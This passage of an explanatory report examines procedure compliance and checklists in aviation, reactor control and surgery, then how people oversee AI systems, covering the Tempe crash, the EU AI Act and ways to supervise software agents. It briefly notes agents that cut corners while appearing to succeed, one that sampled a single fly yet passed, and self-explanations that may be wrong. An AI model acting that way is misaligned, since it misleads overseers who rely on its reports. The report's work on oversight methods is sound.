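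Some of the deviations from procedure on the 60 flights had more to do with the procedure than with the pilots. At one airline, the monitoring pilot was supposed to carry out a series of actions from memory during the descent and then confirm a few of them from a list. Most crews just worked down the list, which did not include a scan of the flight instruments for failures. Another procedure required crews to reconcile their final weight figures just after leaving the gate, while starting engines and taxiing through a crowded area.

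The "1,000 feet to go" call has a similar problem. Pilots missed it about a third of the time, because they have only a few seconds to make it and are often busy with something else. Dismukes and Berman doubt that urging pilots to make the call would help much. An airline might do better to accept that the chime will often come before the call and concentrate on preventing mistakes in the target altitude, since the chime gives no protection if the crew has set the automation wrongly.

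Berman made all of these observations himself. He used the direction of pilots' heads to judge whether they were looking at an item, and he noticed more checklist and operating errors in the aircraft he knew best. The relative frequencies are therefore rough. The differences between crews seem real, though, because crews with many deviations before take-off also tended to have many afterwards (a correlation of 0.54).

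### Deliberate departures

Berman did not try to distinguish between accidental and intentional departures from procedure, but observers do try to in line operations safety audits, which airlines and pilots' unions sponsor jointly. By 2013 a company called The LOSA Collaborative had collected more than 20,000 of these observations from over 70 airlines. According to *Intentionally Noncompliant* (Werfelman, 2013), observers recorded at least one intentional departure from procedure on 49% of the flights. Common examples were running a checklist from memory and continuing an approach that the rules required the crew to abandon.

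Crews who broke rules on purpose also made more unintentional errors:

| Intentional departures on the flight | Average unintentional errors |
|---|---|
| None | 2.1 |
| One | 3.9 |
| Two or more | 7.5 |

All three groups faced about the same number of threats, such as bad weather or difficult instructions from air traffic control, so harder flights probably don't explain the difference. James Klinect, who ran the company, argues that small departures lead to bigger problems. But a careless crew would have more of both even if neither caused the other. The coding adds to the doubt, because observers can't know what a crew intended and classify an error as intentional if the crew keeps repeating it. A crew that forgets the same call five times is therefore counted as breaking the rules intentionally.

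The audits offer more convincing evidence on why crews keep breaking one rule. An airliner on its final approach must be at the right speed, descent rate and position by a set height, or the crew must abandon the landing. About 4% of the audited flights did not meet these criteria. Of those, only 3% abandoned the landing, while 87% landed without incident and 10% landed long, short or well off the centreline. Pilots who ignore the rule are therefore rewarded with an on-time arrival and no apparent harm about nine times in ten. This is the wicked feedback described earlier, and a reminder in the manual is unlikely to outweigh it.

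Some airlines had kept their rate below 1%. They typically asked crews to meet the criteria by 1,500 feet, which left time to correct the speed, and talked to pilots afterwards about what had happened. No randomised trial tested these practices, but they are easy to copy, and the conversations give pilots feedback they would not get from an uneventful landing.

People in process plants give more mundane reasons for departing from written procedures. In a survey of chemical workers and managers by David Embrey, a British human-factors consultant, most respondents agreed that people preferred to rely on their own skill and experience. Most also agreed that people could not finish a job in time if they followed the procedure to the letter. Sasangohar, Peres and colleagues (2018) interviewed workers at high-risk plants and heard complaints about procedures that were out of date and too numerous.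 People's accounts of their own rule-breaking may be incomplete, but a manager can check these complaints by timing a job or comparing a document with the equipment.

### Emergencies that the procedures did not fully cover

Observers on ordinary flights and shifts see few emergencies, so the evidence on those comes from simulators. Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994), in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, analysed 38 runs by reactor crews at two American plants. The crews had detailed emergency procedures and were required to follow them. The researchers wanted to know whether following them was enough, and designed four scenarios to make this difficult:

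- Coolant leaked into a neighbouring system. One step told crews to find and isolate the leak but did not tell them how.
- A similar leak spread to a further system. A procedure for such leaks existed, but some crews could not get to it, because the readings that would have sent them there appeared at the wrong time.
- The plant lost the water supply that carries heat away through the steam generators, while a relief valve leaked. The crews' own attempts to restore cooling produced symptoms much like those of the leak.
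- The same thing happened, but crews restored the water. They then had to return to an earlier procedure, some of whose steps would have cut it off again.

Most crews coped well. They consulted diagrams and alarm printouts that the procedures did not mention, and in the last scenario most recognised that they should not carry out the harmful steps. But in each scenario at least one crew failed to identify the source of the problem, and these failures occurred in about 10% of the runs.

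Crews also made poor judgements about when to start a safety system. In the last scenario, two crews decided against starting it because they attributed the falling readings to the cooling they had just done, when a valve was leaking. In the third, a caution allowed crews to start the system at their discretion if conditions "degraded". Most did not realise they had a choice, and the majority waited until the plant reached a limit where the instructions were firmer. Writers who want people to use discretion evidently need to say so plainly and explain what to consider.

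Following the written procedures also took attention away from thinking about the fault. In the two leak scenarios, some crews split into two groups, one looking for the leak while the other continued with the procedures. These crews reached the procedure for cooling the plant down in an average of 33 minutes, compared with 52 for crews that alternated between the two jobs. The comparison covered only 16 runs, and because crews chose their own method, the better crews may simply have been the ones that split up. Splitting up still seems worth practising, provided both groups report to the same supervisor. In one run, the group looking for the leak shut off cooling water that the other group needed for its next steps, but the crew avoided trouble because the groups had told each other what they were doing.

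Roth and colleagues acknowledge that crews who followed the procedures by rote would eventually have reached steps that prevented severe core damage, though the plant would have deteriorated considerably first. Good judgement therefore gained time and safety margin in these scenarios, but it was not the only safeguard against a meltdown. Because the researchers picked hard cases, the results can't show how often real emergencies require more than the written procedures provide.

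### Crises that a checklist does fit

A checklist can help a great deal in an emergency that its writers foresaw. Arriaga and colleagues (2013) put 17 operating-room teams from three hospitals through a total of 106 simulated crises, such as cardiac arrest. Each team had checklists for half of its crises, chosen at random, and worked from memory in the rest. Teams missed 23% of the life-saving steps when they worked from memory and 6% when they had the checklists.

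This is strong evidence by the standards of the field, because each team served as its own comparison. But every crisis in the trial had a list written for it, and nobody had to recognise that they had the wrong list, as the crew of Flight 1549 would have had to do. The researchers also scored teams on the steps that the lists are meant to prompt, not on survival.

The main lesson for supervisors is that people under pressure can forget steps they know. These experienced clinicians left out nearly a quarter of the steps, which supports the advice to avoid memory items whenever there is time to read.

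### Electronic checklists

An electronic checklist can keep the reader's place, show which items are still open and sense whether a switch has moved. Each of these features would prevent some of the errors that Berman saw on the 60 flights. Boorman (2001) tried to estimate the benefit for airliners by reviewing two decades of accidents and giving an electronic checklist partial credit based on the chance that it would have prevented the accident. The accuracy of this estimate depends on the analyst's guesses about what the crews would have done with the checklist.

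Sensing also brings a risk, because the crew has less reason to check an item that the system ticks off by itself. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) tested this in a simulator with conflicting signs of an engine fire. A checklist with automatic sensing pointed crews to one engine, but the ordinary instruments showed that this engine was recovering and that the other was in worse condition. Three-quarters of the crews with the automatic checklist shut down the engine it indicated, compared with a quarter of those with a paper checklist. Each group had few crews, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but the result is consistent with the experiments on over-reliance.

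A designer could keep most of the benefit by having the pilot read out the position of the flaps before the screen shows what the sensor has found. A mismatch prompts both pilots to look again. If the tick appears first, the pilot's answer is of very little use as a second check. Having the pilot answer first takes longer, so it is best reserved for items that could cause an accident.

In the 1990s, Converse compared paper and computerised control-room procedures in simulated reactor accidents. Operators made fewer errors with the computerised version but took longer to begin their response. The reduction in errors is worth the delay if operators have twenty minutes to respond, but not if they have only two.

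### An 84% fall in errors

The most impressive figure for redesigned procedures comes from the NASA report whose seven steps appear above. Barshi and colleagues state that in "one carefully evaluated case", airline pilots made 84% fewer observed errors with procedures developed this way. The summary containing this claim gives no sample size or study design.

Decision Research's *Human Oriented Procedure Design* probably describes the same project, since one of the NASA report's authors works at that institute and the paper gives a similar figure, about 80%. A team of pilots at a major American airline mapped its normal operations and marked the points where things went wrong. With help from cognitive scientists, they moved many tasks from the approach to the cruise, when pilots have more time, and dropped others altogether. Trained observers rode with crews on their usual routes. The airline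 then taught some of those pilots the new procedures and had them observed again on passenger flights. Errors fell at once, and the improvement was still there in observations four and eight months after the whole airline had adopted the procedures. Critical items improved about as much as routine ones.

Eight months is long enough that novelty probably doesn't explain the fall in errors. But the observers almost certainly noticed which procedures a crew was using, and the published account mentions no comparison group that kept the old ones. Part of the fall may also come from having fewer steps to get wrong. If an airline deletes 40 of 100 steps and pilots get the remaining 60 wrong as often as before, errors per flight fall by 40%. This is a real benefit if the deleted steps were useless, but it doesn't mean that pilots perform any given step more reliably. An evaluator can separate the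 two effects by also reporting errors per step.

Even if the true improvement were half as large, it would compare well with the improvements in most of the training trials. The result also fits the finding from Advanced CRM that crews gained more when the airline changed its procedures along with the training. Employers who want to repeat the exercise should count errors before they change anything. Barshi and colleagues recommend measuring again in a harder season, such as winter if the procedures were introduced in spring, because a new procedure "must be given a chance to fail".

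### The surgical checklist

Surgery has the most evidence on what happens when a checklist moves from a careful trial to general use. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which teams go through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. Haynes and colleagues (2009) studied its introduction at eight hospitals around the world. Deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8%, and complications from 11% to 7%.

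Ontario required its hospitals to report whether they used a surgical checklist. Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared the outcomes of more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted one. Deaths within 30 days fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and complications hardly changed.

More than one explanation may be right. Lucian Leape, an American surgeon and safety researcher, thought it most likely that many teams in Ontario had not really used the checklist. The hospitals reported very high compliance, but self-reports are weak evidence. At an American children's hospital, Levy and colleagues (2012) watched 142 operations for which the records showed full compliance. On average, teams had carried out only four of the 13 checks before the first cut. The eight hospitals in the first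 study had local leaders, training and researchers watching, which a province-wide requirement does not supply.

The first result may also have overstated the checklist's benefit. Haynes and colleagues had no comparison hospitals, so their result would include the effect of any other improvement over the same period. Ontario's patients started with a much lower death rate, which left less room to reduce it. The Ontario data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 20% in the odds of death to a slight rise, so they rule out a halving but not a smaller, useful benefit.

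A Norwegian trial helps to choose between these explanations. Haugen and colleagues (2015) introduced the checklist, with training, to surgical departments at two hospitals in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, but the fall in deaths was not statistically significant. The checklist therefore seems able to prevent harm when teams use it properly, but ordering teams to use it does not ensure that they will. Ticked boxes are a poor measure of whether surgical teams use a checklist properly, as spoken replies of "set" are for pilots.

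### Rules to obey or resources for judgement

Safety researchers disagree about what these departures mean. Sidney Dekker (2003) contrasted two views of procedures. In the first, a procedure is the safest known way to do a job, and safety comes from following it. In the second, which Dekker favours, a procedure is a resource, and safety comes from people's skill in judging when and how it applies.

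One argument for following procedures is that their writers had time, engineering data and the records of past accidents, while the person on shift has a partial view and may be tired or under pressure to keep going. Shared rules also let colleagues predict each other's actions. The strongest argument is that people are bad at learning from their own departures from procedure. Nearly all unstable approaches end well, so a pilot who continues them sees no sign that his judgement is poor until one ends badly.

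Those who see procedures as resources reply that no writer can foresee everything, and the reactor simulations support this view. Even strict compliance requires judgement, because somebody has to decide which procedure applies. Dekker describes a double bind in which people who stick to a procedure that doesn't fit may be blamed for rigidity, while those who adapt it and fail may be blamed for breaking the rules. If observers find deliberate departures on half of all flights and nearly all of those flights land safely, departures alone do not explain accidents. Punishing departures also teaches people to hide them, so managers never hear that a procedure is unworkable.

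Hale and Borys (2013) reviewed the research on both views and proposed a way to combine them, in which organisations would manage rules continuously. The people who use a rule would help write it, managers would monitor where practice departs from it, and either the practice or the rule would then change. This is more useful than choosing one view, but the framework is based on other people's studies and has no results of its own.

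The studies do not settle the dispute because they test different situations. Arriaga's teams did better with a list that fitted the crisis, while Roth's crews needed judgement because their procedures only partly fitted the situation. None of these studies compares a workplace that enforces its rules strictly with a similar one that gives staff more discretion.

### Whether tempo and the cost of error decide

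Slow jobs need rules as much as fast ones, where nobody has time to weigh alternatives. People who have time to think can use it to find reasons for carrying on, as Enbridge's staff did when they ignored the shutdown limit.

When deciding whether to allow a departure from procedure, it helps more to consider whether it moves the system towards a safer state than to consider only how serious an error could be. At a reactor, both a needless departure and a step followed blindly can have serious consequences. Abandoning a landing early, pausing a batch or stopping a pump usually has minor consequences and leaves other options open, while continuing past a limit usually risks more serious consequences and reduces the options. The policy suggested earlier for control rooms, that anyone may stop without asking, can therefore cover every departure towards the safer state. For a departure in the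 other direction, an organisation can require agreement from somebody who is not under the same pressure to continue.

Some systems have no obvious safer state. When Roth's crews ignored the steps that would have cut off their cooling water, they were protecting the function that mattered most, but a crew that had misunderstood the plant's condition could have given the same reason. Supervisors in those runs generally asked the whole crew for its views and got the shift supervisor's approval before departing from a step. A procedure could make this routine by having the person who proposes the departure say which step it affects, what harm the step would do, and which reading would show that the proposal was wrong. This would take perhaps a minute, so it suits control rooms better than aircraft close to the ground.

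People who are allowed discretion also need to know its limits. Dismukes and Berman describe an aircraft that is on course and at the right speed at the height for the final check, but whose engines are not yet at the required power. The rule requires the crew to go around, but the monitoring pilot may say nothing because he can see that his colleague is about to advance the throttles. If the airline merely recommends going around, some pilots will continue bad approaches far too close to the ground. If it forbids any exception while pressing crews to arrive on time, pilots will conclude that the airline does not take its rules seriously, and may treat the rest of the manual the same way. Dismukes and Berman advise airlines to enforce a limit fully if they mean it, and otherwise to state how far pilots may deviate from it.

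Whichever rule an organisation chooses, it has to find out how people apply it. A control room could log each departure from procedure in one line, with the step and the reason, and review the log monthly. If five operators have skipped the same step because the valve is out of reach, the plant should move the valve or rewrite the step. If they have skipped it because nothing ever goes wrong when they do, the supervisor needs to explain what the step is for, or test whether it is needed. Operators will write honest entries only if the first few do not get anyone into trouble.

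## What carries over to people who oversee AI systems

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car driven by Uber's software hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to watch the software and take over if it made a mistake. Uber had given the driver much of the preparation that a human-factors specialist would recommend, so the crash is a useful test of how far such preparation helps people who supervise AI.

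### The Tempe crash

The car was travelling at 45 mph. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), its sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The software repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it discarded her earlier positions. It also could not predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk. It determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber's engineers had programmed it to then hold off hard braking for one second, to avoid braking for false alarms and to let the driver take over. After that second, it would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision, not just to reduce its severity.

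The driver was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Streaming records showed a television programme playing on her account throughout the trip. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

The driver had enough time to stop. A car going 45 mph and braking at 0.7 g stops in just under 100 feet, so she could have taken nearly four seconds to see the woman, decide what to do and reach the brake. Nothing blocked the driver's view. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

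Lack of training doesn't explain the crash. Uber's course lasted three weeks and ended with the approval of an experienced mentor. On a closed track, trainees practised with motorised dummies that stepped out like jaywalkers. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* also describes a daily briefing on software changes and a debriefing after each shift. The driver had completed the Tempe route 73 times with the software in control, and the NTSB found that her knowledge of the system played no part in the crash.

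The course prepared drivers for hazards they noticed, but it could not keep them attentive during hours when nothing happened. Uber required drivers to hold their hands just above the wheel and a foot just above the brake. This position lets drivers act faster, but it doesn't help a driver who has not seen the hazard.

Uber had also removed a safeguard, a second employee who sat in the passenger seat until autumn 2017, watching the car's path and recording unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave the driver a tablet for recording events, and having only one person in each car allowed it to run more cars. A camera filmed the driver, but managers seldom looked at the recordings unless someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, their checks caught 18 drivers breaking the ban on phones. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this driver's recordings,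 and she had received an award for her performance. A driver who looked away would normally have got no feedback, because the car usually drove without trouble and managers seldom checked.

The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

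When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it again put two people in each car. A new camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a break after two, and added training in how the two employees should communicate. It also left on Volvo's emergency braking, which it had previously disabled to avoid interference between the radars. In Volvo's simulations of 20 versions of the crash, this braking system avoided the woman in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed the sensors worked perfectly, but they suggest the braking could have made up for the driver's inattention.

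Nobody can say how much each change helped, because Uber made them all at once and at first tested only on a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph.

### Four present-day jobs

The Tempe driver had seconds to act, but many people who oversee AI work at a different pace. Only the 5.6 seconds in this table is a measurement, and the other entries are judgements based on case reports and the general nature of the work.

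| Job | Time | Feedback | Cost of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | Seconds (5.6 in Tempe) | Clear after a near miss, absent after a harmless lapse | A miss can kill; needless braking usually costs little |
| Remote assistant to a driverless car | Minutes if the car can stop and wait, otherwise seconds | Depends on whether anyone reports what the car did next | As for a safety driver, but with a more limited view |
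| Professional checking AI recommendations | Seconds to minutes per case, set by workload | Often missing, because wrongly rejected people may not come back | Falls mainly on the person being assessed; an appeal may reverse it |
| Person supervising software agents | Seconds to hours, and the agent may keep working meanwhile | Partial, because a wrong method can give a plausible result | From a wasted run to deleted files or misspent money |

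A safety driver who brakes does not find out whether the car would have braked by itself. Engineers can supply that feedback by replaying the event in a simulator. Uber did this after the Tempe crash, and its simulation indicated that newer software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

Professionals who check recommendations often lack time or authority more than skill. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the EU institutions' data protection authority, the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes several such cases. In one, Polish job centres used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could officially override it, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.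 A course on the algorithm's weaknesses would not have helped advisers who were forbidden to override it.

Incentives can undermine oversight even when professionals are free to disagree. The EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests first.

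Software agents, which plan and carry out tasks using other programs, are harder to check because the person overseeing them has to look at more than a recommendation. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a system of five agents that had to find which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The answer is only two words long, but the agents exchanged 90 messages and produced a log of 7,230 words. A person reading 240 words a minute would need about half an hour to read it.

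In 2026 Dhanorkar and colleagues published interviews with software developers who supervise agents. According to Gan and Gan's summary, developers plan the work, monitor it and review the result, and can find the agents' code hard to check. A course that covers only the final review would therefore leave out much of the job.

The number of agents one person can supervise depends on how often each needs her attention and for how long. Suppose each agent asks for a decision every 30 minutes, and she takes five minutes to understand the question and answer it. Six agents would take up her whole hour. With four, she would have 20 minutes an hour to check agents that have not asked for anything. She needs that time because an agent that has made a mistake without detecting it will not ask for help. Employers have to measure both figures for their own work, since they may differ greatly between,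 for example, a coding task and a literature search.

### What overseers need

The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues. Overseers need a way to intervene, the information to judge the system's decisions, the freedom to override them, and intentions that fit the role, such as wanting decisions to be fair. The EDPS adds that employers must allow enough time for review and must not penalise people who override the system.

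Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, propose a more detailed framework, based on discussions at a 2025 seminar of specialists in computing, psychology, law and other fields. They define oversight as a deliberate activity that employers must assign to particular people, and judge its effectiveness by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They divide the work into three layers:

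- Real-time oversight deals with individual outputs, such as a radiologist correcting an AI-written report.
- Systemic oversight looks for patterns across many cases, and may lead developers to retrain or redesign the system.
- Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts.

Within each layer, people monitor the system, assess risks, decide and intervene. Monitoring succeeds only if the relevant signs are available and people notice and correctly interpret them. People can intervene only if they are able and authorised to act and a feasible action exists.

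These conditions help identify the kind of remedy a case needs. In Tempe, the driver could have seen the woman and had a working brake and the authority to use it, but did not notice the danger, so the case called for better protection against inattention. In the Polish job centres, even an adviser who spotted a wrong classification might have been unable to change it, so advisers needed time and authority. Training could help in both cases, but it was not the main thing missing in either.

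Gaube and colleagues turned their framework into a template and applied it to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two people shared responsibility for oversight and that each might leave the work to the other. This shows that the template can expose gaps in a plan, but they did not test whether organisations that use it have fewer harmful errors.

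### What the law asks

The European Union's AI Act covers training and oversight in three articles. Article 4, as adopted in 2024, requires organisations that provide or use AI to do what they can to give their staff sufficient "AI literacy". The European Commission later proposed softening this duty, so employers should check the current wording.

Articles 14 and 26 apply to systems that the law classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring and lending. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard the system's output and stop it safely. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law of 2026, postponed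 the high-risk duties until December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed areas such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

These duties are much less specific than the American rules on recent practice, which set minimum numbers of landings for pilots and shifts for reactor operators. Gan and Gan point out that the AI Act does not say how overseers should keep up their competence when AI does the routine work. The Act does not require a set number of practice cases or a particular detection rate.

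This is partly because the Act covers very different jobs, and no single number would suit both a recruiter and a radiologist. Regulators in each sector could set their own numbers, but they would need to know how much practice is enough, and research has not established this even for pilots. Gaube and colleagues also warn that compliance with oversight requirements is hard to test.

The requirement about automation bias is the easiest to satisfy formally, because an employer could show a slide about it and record that everyone attended. But in the Berlin spacecraft experiments, a warning alone had little effect, while trainees who had seen the aid fail checked it more carefully. Employers who want the requirement to have some effect should therefore expose trainees to wrong advice from the system.

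American rules required even less at the time of the Tempe crash. When Uber began testing in Arizona, the state required only that someone, inside or outside a test car, direct its movement if necessary. Seventeen days before the crash, the governor ordered companies testing with a person in the car to follow federal and state law and the transport department's rules, but added no other safety requirements for those cars. Because Uber's car weighed less than 10,001 pounds, its driver did not need a commercial licence. Automotive Fleet, a trade magazine, reported that the NTSB called on federal regulators to review automated test vehicles before companies could use them on public roads.

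### What fits

Several methods from aviation and control rooms suit AI oversight with little change. Briefings, for example, fit easily because people who supervise agents already set the goal and limits before a run starts. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory where an agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. A researcher there first checked a plot of the left and right legs, because they should alternate when a fly walks and any other pattern meant something had gone wrong.

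This table puts his check into the five-item briefing used for aircraft and reactors. The trigger points and the comparison with the video are illustrative additions.

| Item | Agent labelling leg movements |
|---|---|
| Objective | Label each video frame "ground" or "swing", but only while the fly is walking |
| Threats | One programming language counts frames from 0 and another from 1, so labels can shift by a frame |
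| Indications to watch | A plot of both front legs, and the labels beside ten frames of video |
| Expected behaviour | The legs alternate, and the labels match the video |
| Trigger points | Stop if the legs move together or the labels are consistently a frame out |

The second check is necessary because labels that are off by one frame leave the plot looking normal. The person who sets the task therefore has to know the science well enough to predict how an error would show up. She should also limit the detail in her instructions, because writing out every step may take her as long as doing the task herself.

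Trigger points may work better with agents than with people, because software can enforce some of them. An employer can make an agent stop for approval before it deletes a file or spends money, or after a set number of actions. Enbridge's controllers could talk themselves past a ten-minute limit, but an agent without permission to delete files cannot delete them, as long as the block is outside its control. Employers should reserve approvals for costly or irreversible actions, because a supervisor who has to approve every small step will probably start approving them without reading.

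Employers can also plant test cases in the work of people who review AI output. These should include correct answers reached by a bad method. In one of the laboratory's tasks, an agent had to calculate each fly's average speed, then average the results across the group. It instead used one fly to represent all of them, and its answer happened to be close enough to pass. The researchers discovered this only when they examined the steps. A reviewer who looks only at answers would miss the same fault in a run where the chosen fly was unusual.

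A stop procedure needs more than a button. Passi and Singh advise organisations to specify who may halt an agent, cancel its access to other systems and require a rerun. The procedure should also describe a safe state. A car that stops in a fast lane creates a new danger, and an agent halted halfway through moving customer records may leave some in both places and others in neither. The steps might be:

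1. Pause the agent and any others that depend on its work.
2. Cancel its access to files, accounts and payment systems.
3. Save the log.
4. List what it has changed, and restore anything that is wrong.
5. Have someone who did not set the task approve the restart.

No trial has shown that briefings, trigger points or stop procedures of this kind reduce harm from agents. The case for them rests on evidence from similar jobs and on the low cost of trying them. A company with many supervisors could test the briefing by giving it to some of them, chosen at random, and counting how many planted errors each group catches.

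### What does not fit

Frequent changes to AI systems make experience less useful. A pilot can spend years learning how one type of aircraft behaves, but an AI provider may replace a model within months. If the model changes every month, a reviewer who sees one planted error a day will still be learning the old model's mistakes when the new model arrives. Uber told drivers in daily briefings what had changed in the software, but hearing about a change doesn't give a driver practice with it. An employer should therefore run a fixed set of test cases on each new version to find which errors are new, and retrain people on those first.

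AI systems also have no settled list of failures from which to write abnormal procedures. According to Passi and Singh, an agent can misread the goal, lose track of the context, use a tool wrongly or cut corners while appearing to succeed. It may help to borrow the symptom-based procedures that the nuclear industry uses for unforeseen faults, which protect a few essential functions whatever the cause. A company that lets agents handle its accounts could require that payments match approved invoices, that totals balance and that no record is deleted without a backup. A supervisor could then act on any breach without knowing what the agent had done. This works less well for a legal opinion or a piece of research, where there may be no simple check that shows something is wrong.

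The amount of output is a more serious obstacle. Suppose a system produces 10,000 answers a day, ten of which contain a serious error, and a reviewer has time to read 100. However skilled she is, she has only about a 10% chance of seeing even one of the ten. The employer can still use samples to estimate how often the system fails over several months, which Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight. To protect individual customers, the employer has to direct the reviewer to the riskiest cases or prevent the system from acting on those cases on its own.

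A system's explanations are an unreliable way to check its output. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants with advice from a machine-learning system. When the advice was wrong and came with a simple, limited explanation, the clinicians chose the right treatment significantly less often. Passi and Singh warn that a model's account of its own reasoning may be incomplete or wrong. A procedure should therefore direct reviewers to evidence they can check independently, such as the original document or a measurement.

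### Whether trained oversight can work

In a report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh argue that putting a person in charge of an agent often fails as a safeguard. To intervene usefully, that person needs to understand the system, see what it is doing and have some control over it. They think developers have concentrated on pause buttons and approval requests, which are easier to build than a usable account of an agent's work. Real-time monitoring is especially hard because the supervisor has to interpret a long and changing record while the agent continues to act. More reliable agents will not solve this, since people become complacent when failures are rare.

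They also object that employers may unfairly leave supervisors in what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", where they take the blame for failures that others helped cause. The Tempe driver fits this description only partly, because she could have prevented the crash. But Uber had put her alone in the car, switched off Volvo's emergency braking and rarely checked whether its drivers were watching the road.

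Passi and Singh still want employers to provide training, along with dedicated time, staff and authority. They object to relying on the user alone. Their evidence is strongest on why agents are hard to check. That evidence comes mainly from interviews and fieldwork, including at one laboratory where researchers were testing agents rather than supervising them in routine use. They did not compare trained supervisors with untrained ones.

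The framework by Gaube and colleagues is a partial answer. Even if people cannot catch every error as it happens, others can still find patterns later, change the system or withdraw it. Training can help at each layer, for instance by teaching a radiologist which signs to look for and a safety officer how to recognise when a model's performance is declining. But Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of several interacting agents, and that these may need limits built in before anyone uses them.

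The two positions are closer than they first appear, because training is one condition among several in both, and neither includes evidence of how much it achieves. The experiments on over-reliance suggest that training can help people catch errors of a kind they have already seen, if they have time to look. There is no comparable trial for people who supervise agents over weeks of ordinary work, with changing models and rare failures. It is also unknown whether a trained supervisor would keep their advantage after a model update.

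Employers can reasonably start without those results by timing the work. If a supervisor needs half an hour to check an action that the agent completes in ten seconds, no course will make the supervisor fast enough. The employer then has the same options as a reactor designer whose operators cannot respond in time. It can automate the safeguard or make the agent wait. If neither is practical and the possible harm is serious, the employer should not give the agent that task.
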